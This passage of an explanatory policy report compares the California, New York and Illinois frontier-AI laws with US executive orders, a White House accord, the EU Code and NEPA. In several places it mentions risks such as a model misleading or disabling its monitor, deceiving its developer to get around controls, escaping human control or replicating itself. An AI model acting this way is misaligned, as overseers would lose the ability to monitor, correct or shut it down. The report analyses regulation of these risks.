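A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model. The Act is unclear about whether a company that modifies someone else's model must also count the original developer's computing. The EU addresses this with its one-third rule.

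Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a big technology company therefore counts as large, while an independent start-up with billions from investors and little revenue does not. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not count as large until the following January.

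The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, but no agency in the three states can. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might then need to pass another law.

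### The framework and its ten subjects

Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces, contains the three reporting duties. The first applies to the company as a whole. A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

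1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards according to the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and the safeguards as part of the decision to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
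5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance that ensures staff carry out these processes;
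10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

California's sequence of thresholds, safeguards and a review before release resembles the EU Code's, but the law leaves out almost all of the Code's detail. It does not require written scenarios, a safety margin or a minimum testing period, and a developer may use a single threshold or several tiers.

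The Act requires developers only to describe their approach, so the content is largely up to them. A company could write that it consults outside experts on biological risks and tests everything else itself, and this would arguably cover the fifth subject. Unlike NEPA, which directly requires a study, the Act does not directly require a developer to assess a particular model before release. The duty arises indirectly, because the framework must explain how the company assesses its models against thresholds, and the company must then follow its framework.

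Once a company has published a commitment, breaking it violates the Act, even if the company was free to leave it out. This gives precise commitments legal weight, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, which are harder to break. Publication partly offsets this incentive, since customers, journalists and competitors can compare companies' frameworks. The EU Code does not require developers to publish their frameworks in full.

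The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Under this wording, a company could raise a threshold, release a model that exceeds the old threshold, and publish the change a few weeks later.

### The transparency report on each model

A developer publishes a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, by the time it releases that model. The Act counts a model as released, or "deployed", when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a testing firm access mainly to evaluate the model does not count.

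Every frontier developer must include seven basic items:

- its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the types of output it can produce, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

For a smaller developer, the list of required contents ends there. Suppose the company from the hospital example in the EU procedure had $300 million in revenue last year. The figures are again invented. Its California report could fit on one web page: the site's address, a contact form, the release date, "English and Spanish", "text and code", "software development and security testing", and a rule that customers may not attack systems they do not own. The company would not have to publish that its model took over 22 of 50 simulated hospital networks when testers removed the safeguards, or even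 that it ran the test.

If the same company had $600 million in revenue, it would also have to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model. It might write that it tested the model on simulated networks, that the model reached the second of the company's three thresholds for cyberattacks, that the company then added a filter and restricted access, and that an outside firm repeated some of the tests.

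The Act does not specify whether such a summary must also give the score, the number of attempts, the threshold or the result with the filter in place. It encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. Californians would get a much less detailed account than the EU's AI Office gets from the Model Report, but they could read it on the day of release.

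The developer also has some control over when a report is due. An update requires a new report only if the modification is "substantial", and the developer explains how it decides this under the framework's sixth subject. A company that releases frequent small updates could define "substantial" so narrowly that few of them require a report.

A developer can comply with the Act by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. Large developers were already publishing system cards, so the Act partly turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. A developer can spread the summaries through a long card under any headings, which may make it hard for a reader to find them all or notice that one is missing.

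### Models in use inside the company

Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write software or run experiments, and may never release it. Internal use is not a deployment under the Act, so it does not require a transparency report. California covers these models in two other ways.

The first is the framework, whose tenth subject is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Suppose a company lets an unreleased model run experiments on its computers overnight and relies on a monitoring program to flag anything unusual. The model might learn to mislead the monitor or switch it off, which is the kind of danger covered by the Act's phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company's framework must describe how it would assess and manage that risk, and must also cover the review of assessments before the company decides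 to use a model "extensively" internally. The Act does not define "extensively", so a developer may have some room to argue that a trial by a few hundred engineers does not qualify.

Every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature's stated reason is that the assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety if made public.

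Companies must file summaries of their assessments, but the Act does not set how often they must assess internal use. A company whose framework provides for a yearly assessment might therefore have little to send in the other three quarters. On a three-month schedule, a company could begin relying on a model in January, and the office might first read about the risks in April. That would be too late to inform the decision to start using the model, though the summary could still inform a decision to stop or restrict it.

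The duty still covers models that most other disclosure rules miss. The EU's Model Report is normally due only at release, whereas a California summary can describe a model that customers will not see for another year. Smaller frontier developers do not have to file these summaries or write a framework, and they have to report on internal use only if it leads to a reportable incident.

### Redactions, false statements and employees

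A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act does not require anyone to approve redactions beforehand, and readers cannot check whether they were necessary.

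The Act also forbids any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. As worded, the ban should also cover blog posts and interviews, because it is not limited to the required documents.

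For smaller developers, the ban probably matters more than the seven items. The company with $300 million in revenue does not have to disclose anything about its model's hacking ability, but if it claims that the model cannot help attackers, it must have reasonable grounds. However, the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The Act also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are often the ones who know whether a published summary matches the tests. If they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the Act has been violated, a developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the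 investigation.

Incident reports are the Act's main source of information about events after release. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition covers harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The state can also get a warning before anyone is hurt, because the definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

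### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's law was final, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

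The New York State Legislature's amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original article and replaced it with one close to California's. It also moved the start date from 90 days after the bill became law to 1 January 2027. The two states' laws have almost the same definitions, ten subjects, seven basic items, four summaries, redaction rules and ban on false statements. One difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description. This wording gives New York a better argument against a framework that covers a subject in one vague sentence, though the Act does not define how much detail is enough.

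The New York law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, so it covers a California-based developer whose model operates in New York. It exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI models.

New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the scheme's running costs. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, not its models or their risks. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or the information changes materially. The filings go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity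 and Trust (DIGIT). The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it by 1 January 2027.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. This deadline is much shorter than California's. The developer cannot wait for its investigation to finish, but it may amend the report later.

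New York's statute, like California's, requires a developer to send only a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, though in New York the office must agree to any other schedule. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, from the radio station WRFA, overstates this duty by listing it as "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks". The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance from the department sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

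### Illinois SB 315

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act with little opposition, by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that Anthropic, one of the companies the act regulates, supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

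The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ten subjects, seven items, four summaries and employee protections. Developers must provide the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which should make it easier to compare reports automatically. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, as in New York, and large developers must file a disclosure statement every year.

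The main addition is the annual audit, which California's lawmakers had dropped. A large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the section of the Act that covers the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. The auditor describes any material departures from these requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe or whether the company set sensible thresholds, so a company that faithfully follows lax thresholds could pass.

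The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. Audits begin on that same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statement and the employee protections as the duties that start in 2027. The statute gives no later date for transparency reports, internal-use summaries or incident reports, so on its wording they should also apply from January 2027.

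During 2027, a large developer must summarise for Illinois the assessments it carried out under its framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. In practice this should matter little, because the same companies will already need one in California and New York.

### The three laws side by side

The table sets out the main duties as the statutes stand in December 2026, with New York's current guidance on filing dates.

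| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework (large developers) | Ten subjects | Same ten subjects, "in detail" | Same ten subjects |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | Seven basic items | Same seven items | Same seven items |
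| Additions for large developers | Four summaries | Same four summaries | Same four summaries, machine-readable |
| Internal-use summaries (large developers) | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, within 30 days of the quarter's end, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Disclosure statement (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
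| Critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Employee protections in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have created a national standard in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Each description fits part of the laws. The required contents are nearly identical, so a developer can write one framework and one system card that satisfy all three states. It still has to track three agencies, two incident deadlines and two cycles of disclosure statements, and arrange an audit for Illinois.

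All three states also allow compliance with a federal standard to satisfy some or all of these duties. California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that meets it then satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty. Illinois allows a developer to satisfy the whole Act in this way, but only if the federal standard also requires an equivalent independent audit.

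The contents could diverge later, most easily in New York. Its office may make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a duty to send frameworks to the state. California's and Illinois's Acts contain no similar clause, so lawmakers there would probably have to amend them to ask developers for a fuller assessment.

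## Executive Order 14110 and the federal approach since its repeal

The federal government required developers to report on their frontier models before any of the three states had a law on such models. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its instructions applied only to federal agencies, but section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from private companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the federal programs for examining models before release have since been voluntary, at least on paper.

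### What companies had to report

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automated hacking, and escaping human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer added safeguards to the public version.

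Nobody can know before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce set its own conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure the states later adopted. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, which the state laws do not have.

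Companies had to report on three subjects, on an ongoing basis:

- any current or planned training of such a model, including how the company protected the process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to improve its safety.

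The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not expressly order companies to run such tests, and a company that had run none had no results to report.

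The section also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real training runs are slower. Commerce could therefore learn who was able to train a covered model, even if the owner had no plans to do so.

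### The Defense Production Act as legal basis

A president needs authority from a statute to compel private companies to report. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence.

The Mercatus Center, in a critical account, described the order as driven by concerns about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job displacement, and the Act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. There is a mismatch between the Act and the order as a whole, but it is smaller for section 4.2, which is about weapons, hacking and stolen models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of the reports, made the defence case for them in the Federal Register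 (2024). It argued that military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software increasingly contain AI models, so the government needs to know which models exist, whether they are reliable, how well companies protect them and what enemies could do with them.

BIS wanted the reports partly to decide whether the government should "stimulate development" of dual-use models. An impact statement helps an agency decide whether and how to go ahead with one project, whereas Commerce might have used one of these reports to encourage the development of more models or to pay for better defences against them.

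### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have made the order's general duty a quarterly one. By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. The same would have applied to large clusters, with the network threshold raised to 300 gigabits per second and no condition that the machines be in one data centre. BIS left the biological models for a separate survey.

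Suppose the company from the hospital example planned to start training on 1 September. The notice due on 15 April covers plans up to 15 October, so the company would have to report the run four and a half months before it began. BIS would then send questions on the order's three subjects. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. If training ended in December, the company would have filed three notices before it had a finished model to test.

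No later US law requires information about a particular model so early. Under the state laws, developers first provide it in a summary of risks from internal use or a transparency report at release, when the model already exists. New York's registration comes before development but covers only the company. The proposed rule also had no revenue threshold, and its definition of a company could include a university or a nonprofit research centre.

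Early notice has limited value because, before training, a company can report its computing budget and security plans but not what the model will be able to do. Evidence about risk would have arrived only in later quarters.

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential unless the president determined that withholding them would harm the national defence.

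### What Commerce collected before the revocation

The rule was still a proposal when the order ended, so no company filed a quarterly notice under it. Commerce had already collected some information through a mandatory survey. It issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models.

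The 2024 notice confirms that BIS collected information through this survey, but it doesn't state how many companies replied or what they reported. The replies probably contained more about plans and security than about the behaviour of covered models, since the notice, eight months later, put the 10^26 threshold above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty is therefore known to have produced one round of confidential answers in less than fifteen months.

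### Whether the reporting duty was an assessment

BIS's notice describes the reports as part of "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry" that would inform policy decisions. Like the OTA's work, the reporting duty would have kept part of the government informed about a technology as it developed. But the assessment covered the industry's capacity, and the order did not require Commerce to write a study of any model's effects or give one to Congress.

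The order's wording also counts against the claim, because the drafters explicitly required risk assessments where they wanted them, and required them from public agencies. Section 4.2 required companies to provide "information, reports, or records". Section 4.3 required agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to evaluate the risks of using AI in their sectors, and to send the Department of Homeland Security "an assessment" within 90 days and every year after that.

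In the hospital example, the company would have reported that its model took over 22 of 50 simulated networks without safeguards, and that it then added a filter. It would not have had to estimate how likely an attack on real hospitals was, compare release with delay, or explain why it thought the remaining risk acceptable. The government would not have had to reach its own view either. The equivalent in the bypass case would be sending the agency only the construction plans and the wetland survey.

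The best counterargument is that BIS could have asked for more. Its proposed questions could have covered safety information beyond the three subjects, so officials might have requested the company's reasons for going ahead. The order also told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. With that information and those tools, the government could have written an independent assessment of a model before its release. Section 4.2 supplied evidence at an unusually early stage, but it did not require anyone to write such an assessment.

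### Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer.

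The agreements with CAISI bind only companies that choose to sign. They let government staff examine the model themselves, whereas under section 4.2 Commerce had to rely on the company's account of its own tests. But the public may never learn what the testers found. The Congressional Research Service mentioned proposed legislation that would require evaluation before release.

### The 2026 framework for cybersecurity evaluations

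President Trump signed another executive order on AI, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that officials had worked on it for weeks in response to new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws much faster than people.

Under the order, a developer may submit a model to the government, which measures its hacking abilities with classified tests. If the model reaches a classified threshold, the director of the National Security Agency can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the developer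 and the government choose these partners together, but the order gives no criteria for the choice.

Earlier drafts allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change to 30 because companies could run the review alongside their other preparations "without delaying new model releases". He also expected it to apply only to models with a marked jump in hacking ability. Thirty days is not unusually short, since the EU Code treats 20 business days of testing, about the same length of time, as appropriate for most risks. But a review designed to fit a developer's existing schedule gives the developer little reason to change it.

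The order requires agencies to create the framework but does not require developers to use it. It states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Just Security adds that the order cites no statute that could support a compulsory permit, so courts would quickly block one. The main legal difference from Executive Order 14110 is that the 2023 order could compel reports because it relied on the Defense Production Act. The new order also covers only hacking, whereas the 2023 order covered biological weapons and self-replication as well.

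The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, which included a statement that it should not be interpreted as restricting open models after release. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but suggests a public screen based on computing power or capabilities so that developers would at least know whether the review applies to them.

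Critics doubt that participation is really voluntary. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Two events in June 2026 support this view. The Brennan Center (2026) reports that the federal government suddenly banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about a week after the president signed the order. Later that month, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

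Both events came before the administration had finished the framework, and the Congressional Research Service counts the suspension of Anthropic's model among the administration's "other approaches", so neither shows that the framework itself binds anyone. They do show that a developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider what the government might do if it refuses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". One weakness of this system as a form of assessment is that the government can act against a release without publishing any study of the release's effects.

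### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House after several hacking incidents involving AI agents. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The controls are meant to track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to stop it from breaking into other systems.

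Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as "a start".

The Congress elected in November does not take office until January 2027. The clearest federal development since the election came on 3 December, when officials and the accord's signatories (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI) agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their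 compliance by then.

The auditors could therefore start a year before Illinois's compulsory audits. Their job is to monitor model safety, which might go further than the Illinois auditors' check on whether a company complied with the law. But none of the announced commitments requires a company to study a model's likely effects before releasing it or to publish the auditor's findings. The White House has not announced any penalty for companies that miss a date.

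## Which harms the laws require developers to assess

An AI model can affect people's jobs, health, privacy and safety, but no law requires its developer to study all of these effects. The laws of California, New York and Illinois cover only catastrophic risk, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers only systemic risk. A developer can therefore leave a large and predictable harm out of its assessment if the harm falls outside the relevant definition.

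### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

The definition in SB 53, as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives it, has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them:

- it is foreseeable and material;
- it comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model;
- the developer's activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property;
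- the harm would arise from a single incident;
- in that incident, the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material" and sets no minimum probability. A developer that estimates the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 100,000 has to decide for itself whether that risk is material. It is harder to call a harm unforeseeable once something similar has happened elsewhere.

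The second condition covers the whole life of a model, including tests before release. The word "contribute" extends the definition to harm that other people cause. A terrorist group that builds a weapon bears most of the blame, but the developer must still assess the risk if its model would help substantially.

The threshold for casualties fell while the bill was in the legislature. It was more than 100 deaths in an early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and more than 50 in the committee's later analysis. Both analyses mention only deaths, but the enacted text also counts serious injuries. The financial threshold covers both tangible and intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares. If an attack cost a hospital chain $300 million in repairs and reduced its stock market value by $5 billion, the Act would count only the $300 million.

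The last condition can exclude even mass injuries. Suppose a model miscalculates drug doses in a hospital system and seriously injures 200 patients in one night. That is four times the threshold, but the model has not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control, so the risk is not catastrophic under the Act. The Act also excludes information that is already public, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

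The wording on cyberattacks creates a gap in the hospital example from the EU procedure, where a criminal group uses a model to find a flaw and write ransomware. If the criminals direct the model at each step, a human is supervising the attack, so the second kind of conduct probably does not apply. It would apply if they left the model to work alone. The Act does not specify whose oversight counts, so a developer could argue that an attacker's supervision takes the risk outside the definition.

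New York uses the same definition almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version "virtually identical". The statutes require both a listed type of conduct and harm that meets a casualty or damage threshold. Some summaries make the definition look much wider. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, for instance, lists help with weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control as alternatives to the thresholds.

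New York's main variation is a clause, added by the state legislature, that lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. This could help a developer in court but does not reduce the risks it has to assess. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a stricter test for causation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it used the term "critical harm" and required, among other things, that the harm be a probable consequence of the developer's conduct and that the conduct be a substantial factor. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's.

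### Systemic risk and the Code's Appendix 1

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, which Samwald and colleagues reproduce in the Code, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the models. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no casualty or monetary threshold and does not list specific conduct.

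On its own, this could cover almost any large social effect of AI. Appendix 1 of the Code turns it into a procedure for choosing risks, starting with a broad set and narrowing it in stages.

The company begins with risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

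The company then analyses the nature of each risk. The three features in the definition are "essential characteristics". Six other features count in favour of treating a risk as systemic, such as growing with the model's capabilities or number of users, moving faster than safeguards can, setting off other risks or being hard to reverse. The company also looks at possible sources of the risk, such as the model's ability to deceive, a discriminatory bias or the strength of its safeguards. It then decides which risks are systemic.

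The four compulsory risks skip this selection. Appendix 1 defines them as follows:

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to obtain or more harmful.
2. **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them easier for malicious actors.
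4. **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The first three largely match California's three kinds of conduct, but without the thresholds. The third also covers the criminal group in the hospital example, no matter how closely the group supervises the model. The fourth has no counterpart in the state laws.

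Beyond the four compulsory risks, whether a company must assess a risk depends largely on the word "specific". A company could argue that small, old models also produce biased text and attract lonely users, so these risks are not specific to the most advanced models and it can drop them. But the Code tells signatories to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm, and it names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. A more capable model may also be more persuasive, or employers may trust it with more decisions. Both readings seem defensible, so two honest companies could apply the same appendix and assess quite different lists of risks.

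The AI Act deals with fundamental rights more directly in Article 27, which applies to certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as public bodies and banks that score loan applicants. They must assess how the system will affect people's rights before they start using it, and notify a national authority of the results. Uuk reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027, and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Like a NEPA study, the assessment is done before the action and focuses on the people affected, but it examines only one use of a system, and the developer of the underlying model does not have to write it.

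### How far NEPA reaches

The law does not require an impact statement to cover everything, though the length of these statements has helped give them that reputation. The Supreme Court has limited the law twice in ways that matter for AI.

*Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) arose from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged one of its two reactors. The operator wanted to restart the other. A residents' group argued that the regulator had to study how the restart would affect their psychological health and the stability of the surrounding communities. The Court accepted for the sake of argument that psychological harm can be a health effect, but held unanimously that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. It reasoned that the residents' distress came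 from the risk of another accident, and that a risk is not in itself a change in the physical environment.

Congress added its own limit in 2023. The original statute required agencies to describe "the environmental impact of the proposed action", while the amended text requires them to describe only the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects". Courts had already read the law in roughly this way, so the amendment mostly confirmed existing practice.

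*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. The federal board that approved it had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court found this inadequate because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that an agency must consider effects of its own project that appear later or further away, such as runoff that harms fish downstream, but need not study separate projects that other people may build as a result. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far to take the analysis.

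Deliberate attacks are a harder case, and the closest to AI misuse. In 2006 a federal appeals court in California held that the nuclear regulator could not refuse outright to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a spent-fuel storage site. In 2009 an appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in a case about a New Jersey reactor, reasoning from *Metropolitan Edison* that the attackers' decision broke the causal chain. Under that reasoning, the law may treat a predictable crime as someone else's act.

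The state AI laws go further on this point. They require a developer to assess what terrorists might do with its model, even though the decision to do it would be theirs.

### One invented release under each definition

Suppose the company from the hospital example is about to release a general assistant, and its staff have written down six possible harms. (The harms and figures are invented.)

- The model could guide a small group through making a virus that kills thousands.
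- Agents running on the model, without anyone's instruction, could hack into forty companies over a year and steal $30 million from each.
- Employers could use it to replace 200,000 office workers.
- Some users could become emotionally dependent on it.
- The data centres that run it could use as much electricity as a small city.
- It could rank women lower than equally qualified men when it screens job applications.

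NEPA does not apply to a private release, so the last column imagines that a federal agency were releasing the model itself.

| Possible harm | US state laws | EU Code | NEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Must assess | Must assess | Uncertain; courts disagree about deliberate attacks |
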